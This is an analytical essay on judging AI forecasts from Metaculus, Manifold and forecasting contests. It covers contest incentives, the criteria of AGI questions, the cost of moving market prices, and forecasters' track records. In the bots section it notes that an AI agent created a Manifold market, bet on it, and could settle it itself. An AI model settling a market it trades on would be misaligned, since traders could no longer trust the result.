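A prize for the top scorer can give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Suppose a contest has one question, whether a country will sign an AI treaty this year, and only the top scorer wins. Carla and 100 rivals all think the chance is 70%, and the rivals all say so. If Carla also says 70%, everyone ties and she has a 1 in 101 chance of the prize. If she says 71%, she beats all of them whenever the country signs, which is a 70% chance. The exaggeration barely reduces her expected accuracy, raising her expected Brier score (lower is better) from 0.2100 to 0.2101.

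An error of one point wouldn't mislead anyone, but rivals can reason the same way, and each then wants to go slightly further than the rest. The distortion can also be large from the start. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By saying 95% instead, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

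Some forecasters choose their predictions to improve their chance of placing well in a contest. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball contest run by Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Landgraf modeled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

The temptation to misreport probabilities is greatest in short contests, where luck matters most. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competing against 30 others on five questions, under Metaculus' scoring rule of the time. When honest, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, hardly better than the 9.7% expected if the top three were picked at random. Distorting one answer raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions,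 distorting one answer helped much less.

Even over fifty questions, luck has a large effect on how forecasters rank. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, only two of the ten best human forecasters in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer cup. A single tournament win shouldn't lead an official to give someone's views on AI much extra weight.

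Adding more questions doesn't remove every reason to be dishonest. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024), the clear leader has a reason to move their forecasts toward everyone else's. Suppose one forecaster knows that each of 32 events has a 90% chance, while everyone else says 50%. If the leader says 90% each time, at least 23 events must happen for them to win, but if they say 70%, 20 are enough, so the less accurate forecast is safer. The leader gains almost nothing by switching, though, because at least 23 of the events will happen more than 99.9% of the time. The paper also shows that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and neither knows how good the other is, which is probably closer to most real tournaments.

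These distortions affect a crowd's forecast less than an individual's. A few extreme entries barely move a median like the one Metaculus publishes. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average is more accurate when the forecasts are exaggerated than when they are honest. Averages are often too close to 50%, and exaggeration can offset that.

### Contests that reward honesty

The simplest remedy is to pay all forecasters according to a proper scoring rule, so that nobody gains by beating a rival. Organizers rarely do this, because one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to pay out. Hypermind's profit-based prizes are a partial remedy.

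For organizers who want a single winner, Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery. They prove that a contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, with no element of chance, cannot always make honesty strictly the best choice. In their lottery, everyone starts with an equal chance of the prize, and that chance rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the average of the others. Exaggerating to 71% in the treaty contest would push Carla's chance very slightly below 1 in 101, so Carla has no reason to do it.

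The drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins any one question, since even a perfect forecast can at most double a person's chance. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version guarantees honesty only when forecasters see the events as unrelated. AI questions are often related, since one unexpectedly capable model could settle a dozen of them.

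*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports no known use of such a lottery in a meaningful competition. Organizers don't like choosing winners partly at random, and the lottery needs many more questions than an ordinary contest to find the best forecaster. The paper proposes scoring each person against the most accurate combination of the other entrants' forecasts, which the organizers calculate once the results are in. Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. Someone who said 6% scores badly against the outcome but well against a combined forecast of 4%. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted people's performance on other questions better than ordinary scores did.

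This method would reduce the role of luck, but it has a weakness that matters for AI. If nearly all the entrants share a mistaken view, the combined forecast may be wrong too, and someone who rightly disagrees could lose points. Srinivasan and colleagues also found the method too complex for them to analyze its incentives directly.

### Three ways of paying play-money traders

Theory gives reasons to distrust prizes for rank, and *Predictive Power of Markets* (Luckner, 2008) tested them in a real market at the University of Karlsruhe during the 2006 football World Cup. The study randomly divided 60 students into three groups of 20, and each group traded play money on the last 20 matches. Each match had three possible results, a win for either team or a draw at the end of normal time. The average payment was 50 euros in every group, but the groups earned it in different ways.

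| How Luckner paid the group | Matches where the highest-priced result occurred | Average price of the actual result (out of 100) | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 euro each, regardless of success | 7 of 20 | 40.8 | 1,520 |
| 500, 300 and 200 euro to the top three, nothing to the rest | 9 of 20 | 51.7 | 962 |
| In proportion to final play-money balance | 4 of 20 | 26.6 | 1,319 |

Prizes for the top three students worked best, and forecasts made under proportional pay did worse than picking one of the three possible results at random. Luckner had expected proportional pay to work best, since every good trade earned the student more money.

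The main reason seems to be caution. The prices of the three results should have added up to about 100, because one of them had to happen. In the group with proportional pay, the total averaged only 53. Those students could lose part of their 50 euro on any trade, and a separate test showed that about three-quarters of the students who took it disliked risk. Too few of them offered to sell at any moment for anyone to buy all three results at those low prices and profit.

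The evidence is weaker than it looks. Luckner reports that the gap between 9 correct matches and 4 was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but that is roughly the p-value one gets by treating the prize group's 45% as its exact long-run success rate. A standard test that allows for luck in both groups gives about 0.09, which is not significant by the usual standard. The differences in average price weren't significant either.

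Still, the experiment gives no sign that prizes for rank ruin a play-money market. Traders who exaggerate can lose play money to others who take the opposite side. The students on fixed pay made the most trades, far more than Luckner required, so interest in football or in the game itself must have motivated some of them. But they didn't trade on four matches, and their prices had no statistically significant relationship with the results. Luckner warns against concluding that prizes would beat real money in public markets, which attract people who are more willing to take risks.

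### Whether reputation works over ten years

Ranks, prizes and job offers depend mostly on questions that have already resolved. Someone who forecasts today whether general AI will arrive by 2036 may have to wait ten years for a final score. By then the platform may have closed, or the forecaster may have stopped using it.

Sempere and Lawsen found a forecaster who openly said so, ranked in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site run by a Georgetown University research center. One question asked whether the American government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. The forecaster commented that a lawsuit would bring a lot of points, while a "no" result was probably five years away, adding, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then."

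That comment shows a bias as well as a lack of effort. A question about whether something will happen by 2036 can resolve YES at any time before then, but usually resolves NO only at the deadline. Anyone who cares mainly about next year's ranking therefore has a reason to overstate the chance of YES. This would make forecasts of when general AI will arrive too early. On questions about extinction, forecasters instead have a reason to understate the chance of YES, because nobody would be left to reward them for being right.

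A badly designed score can make the bias much worse. When Sempere and Lawsen were writing, Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's errors over the time a question was open. Suppose an AI incident has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the next two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves NO after a year. If the incident happens, the forecast from those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52. A forecaster who believed the chance was 10% would therefore get the best expected score by forecasting 74%.

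Reputation can still have some effect on long questions, because other people judge forecasts before the answer is known. A forecaster who makes an absurd prediction about 2036 may look foolish now. On Manifold, a trader can also make a profit within weeks if others come to agree and the price moves. But both incentives reward people for anticipating what other forecasters will think, which encourages accuracy only if the crowd is moving toward the truth.

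### Who the forecasters are

If forecasters care what their peers think, it matters who those peers are. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an informal survey of Manifold users in which most respondents lived in the United States and leaned toward the Democratic Party. Most also said they were interested in or aligned with the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning in which AI risk has long been a major topic. Many said the same of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes. Users chose whether to answer the survey, so the results may not be representative.

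Manifold told investors in a letter that a "significant fraction" of its active users come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the trading firm Jane Street. These users may know more about AI than almost any other crowd. But many have read the same essays and heard the same arguments, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Some also make forecasts about the companies they work for.

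Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a large crowd. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Metaculus' 1% forecast for extinction came from 168 people. If the correlation were 0.3, their average would be about as good as that of three independent forecasters, and so would the average of 1,900 people. Nobody has measured the true correlation for these questions, and the survey covered Manifold rather than Metaculus, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

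It is hard to tell whether any error these forecasters share makes their estimates too high or too low. People who worry about AI may be more likely to join these sites, which would push forecasts of disaster up, but a median of 1% for extinction is lower than one would expect from a crowd of alarmists. It is better to look for forecasts from people with different backgrounds than to adjust the number based on who made it, which would be guesswork.

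### Bots as forecasters

Some of the forecasters are bots. Rasooly and Rozzi wrote in 2025 that bots made a "large portion" of trades on Manifold, though the researchers gave no percentage. Many of these bots look for prices that seem wrong and trade against them, but the researchers' own price experiment showed that the bots miss some.

More recent bots use language models to form their own opinions. The Asterisk author's company entered AI forecasters in a play-money market in January 2024, and they beat most human traders even with the models available then. In 2026, three agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 traded on Manifold and commented on a market about that year's AI developments. Another AI agent, Terminator2, held more than a dozen positions on the site. It also created a market on whether an AI agent would trade profitably, set the opening probability at 45% and bet YES. Since whoever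 creates a Manifold market normally settles it, an AI agent can write a question, trade on it and decide the result.

Cash markets have plenty of bots too. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) examined 2.3 million accounts and found that about 1 in 200 traded around the clock, and that those accounts made more than 60% of all trades. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, inferred which accounts were bots from their trading hours, so its count may include some accounts that people share and miss bots that trade only part of the day.

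Metaculus keeps bots separate from people more carefully. Its Community Prediction leaves bots out by default, and Metaculus (2026) lets them enter the site's most popular human tournament but not win its prizes. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers bot developers $175,000 a year in prizes through separate contests, and also runs major AI models on most of the site's open questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots, including 62 of Metaculus' own, forecast on 297 questions. People in the Community Prediction may still consult AI models before they forecast, and the site's bot filter can't detect that.

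A bot's involvement is no reason to dismiss a forecast. An AI system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, behind two humans. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Bots are also cheap to run, so they can keep updating their forecasts on a question about 2036 long after people have lost interest in its distant reward.

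The greater risk is counting the same opinion twice. Bots built on the same few language models are likely to make similar mistakes, just as people who read the same essays do. A bot's trades may also move a Manifold price toward the Metaculus forecast, and the two forecasts will then match without being independent. An official who sees them match on an AI question should check the Manifold market's traders and comments for accounts copying Metaculus.

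## Checking the question's wording and the market's depth

A forecast from skilled, independent forecasters can still mislead an official. The rules for settling the question may describe something quite different from its title, or one person may have moved the price with a purchase worth about a dollar. An official can check for both in a few minutes on the question page.

### What Metaculus' AGI questions require

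Metaculus has two long-running questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. One asks when a "weakly general" system will arrive, and the other asks when a "general" one will. In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. The median for the general system has since moved to April 2030. People quote both medians as the date of AGI, although the two questions have no test in common.

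| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Average at least 90% on a large exam covering many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
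| Reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, on the first attempt |
| Learn the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions |

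Metaculus requires a single system to meet all four criteria on its list. A set of specialized programs joined together doesn't count, so the system that builds the model car should also be able to describe its progress.

These criteria fit some decisions badly. An AI system could do all the paperwork in a ministry and still fail to meet the general question's criteria because it can't build a model car, so that question's date is probably too late for an official preparing for job losses in offices. The same date may be too early for an official preparing for robots in factories, since one successful demonstration is enough and the robot doesn't have to be reliable or cheap. Neither question has a criterion on cyberattacks or biological weapons, which are often why people want a date.

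Another Metaculus question shows how misleading the titles can be. It asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and its median was 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030 for superintelligence, several months before the October 2030 median for "general" AI. Medians don't add up exactly, but the criteria can explain this odd order. A system could think far better than any person and still lack the robotic skills to build the car, as the "general" AI question requires.

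Nobody knows how many of the 1,900 forecasters on the general question have read its criteria closely. Some may be forecasting their own idea of AGI, in which case the median combines answers to several different questions.

### How the medians have moved

Anthony opened the weak question on 18 January 2020, and the general one followed on 23 August. The medians up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The March 2026 median comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the question page, and the rest come from Metaculus.

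| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| January–February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

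Both medians fell by more than 15 years between 2022 and 2023, which The Decoder attributes mainly to progress in language models. The earliest figures were also poor evidence, since the weak question started with only about 20 forecasters.

Since 2023 the medians have moved in both directions. The general median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025, slipped by more than three years, and had returned to almost the same day by December 2026. Between those two readings, the time left to prepare shrank by a third, from five years to a little over three.

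By contrast, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was about two years away in January 2025 and still about two years away in July and October. This is partly because each month that passes without an arrival removes the earliest dates from the forecast, which pushes the median later. But AI improved quickly that year, so one would expect the progress to have outweighed this effect. The question's criteria probably explain why it didn't.

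### Why a question can stay open after AI has done harder things

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Within days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. According to the company, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it.

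Neither Metaculus question closed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI or named a test. Metaculus lets a developer's statement settle the general question, but only if the developer credibly says that an existing system can meet the listed criteria. A stated belief that AGI has arrived doesn't meet this condition, because it isn't a claim that Astra can do specific tasks such as building the Ferrari.

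The main obstacle on the weak question may be an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considered the other three criteria met by February 2026. He credited GPT-3 with handling the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test. In 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* had argued that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only one in which people actively tried to make the machine fail.

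AI can learn unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested Astra on games without instructions, and on 96% of the levels Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester. That result doesn't count toward the Metaculus question, because the question requires a different game. Learning an Atari game from the screen in under 100 hours may be harder than it sounds. But laboratories have little commercial reason to try, since a good score on a 1980s game would impress few customers.

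On a related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, which allows only 30 minutes of play, the median forecast in December 2024 was 27 July 2025. By about May 2025, the median had moved to 29 January 2026, a delay at least as long as the time that had passed. Only about 60 people had forecast on the question.

The other criteria are also open to dispute. Mollick's three passes came from three different models, while the question requires a single system. The SAT criterion also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. OpenAI hasn't published what it trained GPT-4 on, so no outsider can confirm that GPT-4 qualified. Earlier Metaculus questions about AI had similar problems. On some, the results showed less progress than forecasters expected because nobody had attempted the benchmark. On another, a team had met the technical requirement but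 hadn't submitted the work to a journal, as the question required.

A median of 2027 or 2030 therefore combines forecasts of when AI will gain an ability and when someone will make the effort to demonstrate it. For safety policy, the ability usually matters more, and it may come years before the demonstration.

### A looser question on Manifold

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had the opposite problem, because it named no tests. It defined AGI as AI that can understand, learn and solve a wide variety of problems much as a person does, including by learning quickly and from experience. In April 2025, the price was 5%, and 316 people had traded on the question.

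The same author had opened a copy of the market for each year up to 2048. On these copies, the chance of AGI arriving was 34% before 2028 and 52% before 2029, which puts the median late in 2028. Metaculus' medians that spring were around early 2027 for weakly general AI and 2030 for general AI. Manifold's traders could have agreed with Metaculus' forecasters about everything AI would do and still named a date more than a year from either Metaculus median.

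Some of the copies also contradicted one another. Traders gave AGI a 79% chance of arriving before 2038 but a 78% chance before 2039. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because anything that happens before 2038 also happens before 2039. The gap is tiny, but it suggests that few people were watching the markets for distant years.

Then the author deleted their account, and the traders had to work out what the rules meant. A user called dreev, apparently acting as a moderator, proposed settling all the copies by another Manifold market, on when an AI will pass a demanding Turing test. That market's criteria were still a draft, according to its description, although Manifold used the market for the countdown clock on its AI page. Dreev disclosed having bet on NO.

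Several traders objected that a Turing test had little to do with AGI and would drop the requirement to learn from experience. They also couldn't agree on what that requirement meant. One said that a model that takes extensive notes might meet it, or that the model might have to retrain itself constantly. Others wanted to cancel the markets and refund everyone, but another trader objected that people would lose profits they had made years before. About three weeks after the proposal, someone posted a study in which people mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Under a Turing-test rule, traders would have had to argue about whether the study's test was demanding enough.

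A price of 5% made sense in April 2025 under nearly any of these readings. The prices for 2030 and later are harder to interpret because they depended partly on which reading would be used to resolve the question.

### Who settles the question

Some Manifold questions depend openly on one person's opinion. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will settle according to whether its author feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Seven people had traded on it, and the price was 76%. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* could settle at a percentage reflecting its author's "subjective credence" instead of YES or NO, though the author promised not to trade on it.

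Relying on experts doesn't remove the problem. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required "industry experts" to agree that it had happened, without specifying which experts or how many. One trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was more precise. It would resolve YES if either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, both AI safety researchers, acknowledged that an AI had done it. But the deadline in its title was originally "by 2025", which some readers would take to exclude 2025 itself. Manifold changed it to "by the end of 2025" in July 2024, long after trading began.

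A few people's judgment can also decide Metaculus' general AI question. If nobody demonstrates a qualifying system and no developer vouches for one, the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses can settle it by majority vote. However the question is settled, the official date will be the day someone first publicly described the system. That could be long before the ruling, so the fact that the question is still open is weak evidence that no qualifying system has appeared.

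Settlement can also come very late. A few years ago, a user who had written many of Metaculus' AI questions promised to settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but still hadn't done so eighteen months later. Until someone settles such questions, they are missing from the platform's accuracy record, and their displayed forecasts may date from before the answer was known.

A short calculation shows how much the rules matter. Let *e* be the chance that the event happens before the deadline, *a* the chance of a YES ruling if it does, and *b* the chance of a YES ruling if it doesn't. Traders who understand the rules should then set the price at

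price = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*, so *e* = (price − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose a market on AGI by 2030 stands at 40%, and an official thinks there is a 5% chance of a YES ruling if AGI hasn't arrived. If a real AGI would get a YES ruling 80% of the time, the market price implies a 47% chance of AGI. If it would get one only 60% of the time, because nobody may have run the required tests by then, the same price implies 64%. Nobody can look up these probabilities of a YES ruling, but trying a few plausible values shows whether the question's wording could change the decision.

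### What it costs to move a price

A well-worded question can still have a bad price if its market holds very little money. Market depth is how much someone must spend to move the price by a given amount. On Manifold, it depends mainly on the formula the automated market maker uses. Rasooly and Rozzi describe the simplest version, the constant product rule.

The market maker holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, and the price of YES is *n* / (*n* + *y*), so YES gets more expensive as the market maker runs short of it. When a trader spends *x* mana on YES, two things happen:

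1. The market maker turns the *x* mana into *x* YES shares and *x* NO shares and adds them to its reserves. It can do this safely because one YES share and one NO share together always pay exactly 1 mana.
2. It then gives the trader YES shares until the two reserves, multiplied together, equal *y* × *n* again.

If a market maker holds 1,000 YES shares and 1,000 NO shares, the price is 50% and the product of the reserves is 1,000,000. When someone spends *x* mana on YES, the product stays the same, so the market maker then has 1,000 + *x* NO shares and 1,000,000 / (1,000 + *x*) YES shares. For the price to reach 55%, the market maker must hold 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.222 times as many NO shares as YES shares. So (1,000 + *x*)² = 1,222,222, which makes 1,000 + *x* about 1,105.5 and *x* about 105.5 mana.

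The trader gets about 201 shares for this. In early 2024, when Manifold sold 100 mana for a dollar, the purchase would have cost about $1.06. A new user who spent all 1,000 free mana on the same market could push it from 50% to 80%.

The general formula for buying YES is

cost = √(*y* × *n*) × (√new odds − √old odds),

where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. The cost rises in proportion to the reserves, so a market with ten times as many shares costs ten times as much to move. To work out the cost of lowering a price, use the odds of NO instead.

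| Change in price | Cost with reserves that began at 1,000 each |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 106 mana |
| 50% to 80% | 1,000 mana |
| 1% to 5% | 129 mana |
| 5% back to 1% | 5,591 mana |

The last two rows show why a low price on an AI disaster is much easier to push up than to push down. Someone can raise the price from 1% to 5% for 129 mana, but bringing it back down by buying NO takes 5,591 mana. If the disaster doesn't happen, the trader who bought NO makes only 129 mana, or about 2%, and may wait years for it if the question is distant. An official who sees a jump from 1% to 5% should therefore check whether a single buyer caused it before looking for news that might explain it.

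Actual costs can differ from these because Manifold's version of the formula lets a market open at a price other than 50%, and because other users' standing offers make a price more expensive to move. Users don't need to calculate this for a live market, since Manifold's trading panel shows how far a purchase would move the price before they confirm it.

Trading volume is a poor substitute for this check, because two people trading back and forth can produce a lot of it. The market on AGI before 2026 had about 230,000 mana in trades, yet one user moved the probability from 10% to 5% with 4,000 mana.

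### How long a push lasts

Thin markets would matter less if other traders quickly corrected uninformed purchases. Rasooly and Rozzi measured how quickly that happens in an experiment on 817 Manifold markets, using random five-point pushes to the price. AI was the most common subject, with 103 markets.

The researchers had raised some markets and lowered others, which created a gap of ten points between the two groups. After a week the gap was 7.5 points, so other traders had reversed 25% of the change. They had reversed 31% after 30 days and about 44% after 60. If someone with no information pushes a price from 30% to 35%, it should still be almost four points too high a week later and nearly three points too high after two months.

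The one-week result is precise, but the 60-day result has a large enough standard error that the true reversal could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 71%. Even at 71%, a noticeable part of the push would remain.

Some kinds of market corrected themselves faster than others:

| Feature of the market | Reversed after a week, with the feature | Reversed after a week, without it | *p*-value of the difference |
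|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| More trading than usual in the past day | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| More traders than the median market | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| More total trading than the median market | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the researchers didn't assign these features at random, so something else about the markets may explain the differences. Still, the differences are all in the expected direction, and they suggest that an official should pay more attention to recent activity than to a market's lifetime total. A matching Metaculus question probably helps because traders can compare the two numbers. This makes the Manifold price harder to distort, but the price then adds less to what Metaculus already shows.

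The experiment probably understates how much a determined person could manipulate a market. The researchers made one purchase per market and didn't trade again to hold the price, whereas someone who wanted to mislead officials could keep buying. Much heavier buying might look suspicious and lead more traders to bet against it, but the experiment didn't test that.

Rasooly and Rozzi's sample also leaves out the markets that matter most here. They excluded any market that wouldn't settle by the end of 2025, because very long markets are less typical of other platforms, though they acknowledged that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. They also excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and those that would cost more than 200 mana to move by five points. The results therefore apply to short-term markets that take fairly little mana to move. A 44% reversal in two months is probably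 optimistic for a Manifold market on AGI in 2036, though nobody has measured this for such a market.

Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment on Manifold's cash markets, which used sweepcash. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they moved 110 of these markets up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The eight-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down shrank to 4.6 points in six days, a reversal of 42%. That is faster than in the main experiment, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 78%. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, reversal was 43% with sweepcash and 51% with mana, so the follow-up is not good evidence that cash protects a market from being pushed. It also excluded questions settling after 2026, and it ended early for some markets because Manifold shut sweepcash down.

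### Depth without a market

Nobody can buy influence over a Metaculus median, but the median may come from very few forecasters. On Metaculus, 1,900 people have forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Only 41 have forecast whether AI companies will have activated a "windfall clause", a promise to share enormous profits, five years after AGI, and only 17 have forecast world income per person at that point, counting digital people. If three people with high estimates joined those 17, the median would move from the 9th-lowest of the original forecasts to between the 10th and 11th, which could be a large change if the forecasts are spread out.

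Different sites can also give very different forecasts for the same question. A Manifold market that copies the criteria of Metaculus' general AI question had an expected date of 2036, several years later than Metaculus' median. Part of the gap may arise because Manifold reports an expected value on a scale that runs to 2100, and a small chance of a very late date raises an expected value far more than a median. Metaculus' figure still deserves more weight because the Manifold market had only 23 traders.

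### A checklist before using the number

- Put the resolution criteria in the briefing next to the number, along with the date someone retrieved it.
- Describe one way the question could resolve YES without affecting the decision, and one way the feared event could happen without a YES. If either is likely, look for a better question.
- For each test in the criteria, find out whether anyone has run it on a current system.
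- Check who will settle the question, whether they are still active on the site and whether they have bet on it.
- On Manifold, enter a trade without confirming it to see what a five-point move would cost. If the answer is under 200 mana, the market is as easy to move as those in the experiment.
- Look at the last week's trades. If one account caused a recent jump and gave no reason, use the earlier price as well.
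- On Metaculus, check the number of forecasters and how recently the forecast has moved.
- Compare the number with neighboring ones, such as the same question for a later year, and distrust both if they contradict each other.

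## How forecasters have done on AI questions

Even a well-worded question with hundreds of forecasters will get a poor forecast if nobody can predict the subject. In 2023, Metaculus and some of its readers argued publicly about whether anyone could predict AI.

### The 2023 dispute over Metaculus

In March 2023, an outside analysis put the Brier score of Metaculus' Community Prediction on AI questions at 0.237 (lower is better). Always saying 50% gives 0.25, and the crowd's forecasts looked barely better than that. Metaculus replied that the figure covered only a small part of its AI questions. It then scored all its resolved AI questions, 64 of which were yes-or-no and 88 of which asked for a number or a date.

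| Forecast | Brier score on 64 yes-or-no questions | Equivalent score on 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by past performance | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| A forecaster who knows nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The numerical score treats each forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts. For example, a forecast of how much money a laboratory will raise next year implies some probability that the total will be at most $1 billion, at most $2 billion, and so on. The score is the average Brier score over all these cutoffs. On this measure the crowd beat the know-nothing forecaster by 44%, compared with 17% on the yes-or-no questions.

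The numerical baseline is easier to beat, though, because it spreads its probability evenly over whatever range of answers the question writer chose to allow. If that range runs to $100 billion and nobody informed expects more than $10 billion, even a rough guess will do much better than the baseline.

Metaculus' main defense was that AI questions are hard. Someone who knew the exact probability of every event would still expect a score worse than 0.207 on any event with a probability between about 30% and 70%. Good forecasters who face many such events can therefore end up with a score near 0.25, but their forecasts are then less useful for making decisions. An official deciding whether to prepare for an event learns little from a forecast of 45%, even if 45% is exactly right.

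The critics were also right that AI was a weak subject for the site. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) notes that even the corrected score was worse than Metaculus' average over all its questions. Always forecasting the base rate is harder to beat than always forecasting 50%. If a third of the AI questions had resolved YES, someone who said 33% every time would have scored 0.222, and the Community Prediction's 0.207 would be only 7% better.

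The better score, 0.182, belongs to the Metaculus Prediction, which Metaculus has since retired. Anyone citing the 2023 results to defend a current Metaculus forecast should therefore use 0.207.

### What 64 questions can show

Suppose a forecaster says 30% on each of 64 unrelated questions and is right about the odds. Each forecast scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, so the expected average is 0.21. The standard error of that average is about 0.023, so luck alone would put it between 0.165 and 0.255 about 95% of the time. The same forecaster could therefore look quite skilled or slightly worse than someone who says 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

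Metaculus ran a similar simulation with its crowd's actual forecasts and found that, even if they had been perfectly calibrated, the crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore reasonable evidence that the crowd knew something, but we can't tell from it whether the crowd was good or mediocre. The gap between the critics' 0.237 and Metaculus's 0.207 is also small enough to be due to chance. Halving the margin of error would take about 256 questions, or more if their outcomes are related, as outcomes in AI often are.

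The result for the numerical questions is firmer. When Metaculus resampled the 88 questions to test for luck, less than 0.1% of the time did the crowd do as badly as a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible answers. But in the comments below its reply, Metaculus acknowledged that the crowd's ranges were too narrow on the numerical questions it got most wrong. That is a reason to plan for dates somewhat outside the range beside a Metaculus median.

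Metaculus also warned that its AI category mixes very different subjects, including export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields. A good score across all of them doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of when AI will gain a dangerous ability.

Metaculus doesn't appear to have published a newer analysis of this kind. Its reply pointed readers to the track record page, which has a filter for AI questions, so an official can look for an up-to-date score there. It also helps to check how many questions the score covers and how early or late in a question's run Metaculus measured the forecasts, because forecasts look much better just before the answer becomes known.

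Evidence about prediction markets in general can't establish how accurate they are on AI questions. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts on four platforms and found that events priced at a given probability happened about that often. If AI questions are a small part of such a sample, their errors could nearly all go in one direction without much effect on the overall result.

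### Which way the early errors went

Prieto checked whether forecasts tended to be too high or too low in a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The tournament offered prize money, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Across all 69, Metaculus' forecasts were too high about as often as too low.

That balance came from errors that canceled out. Metaculus forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of these overestimates matter little for AI policy, such as those about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI.

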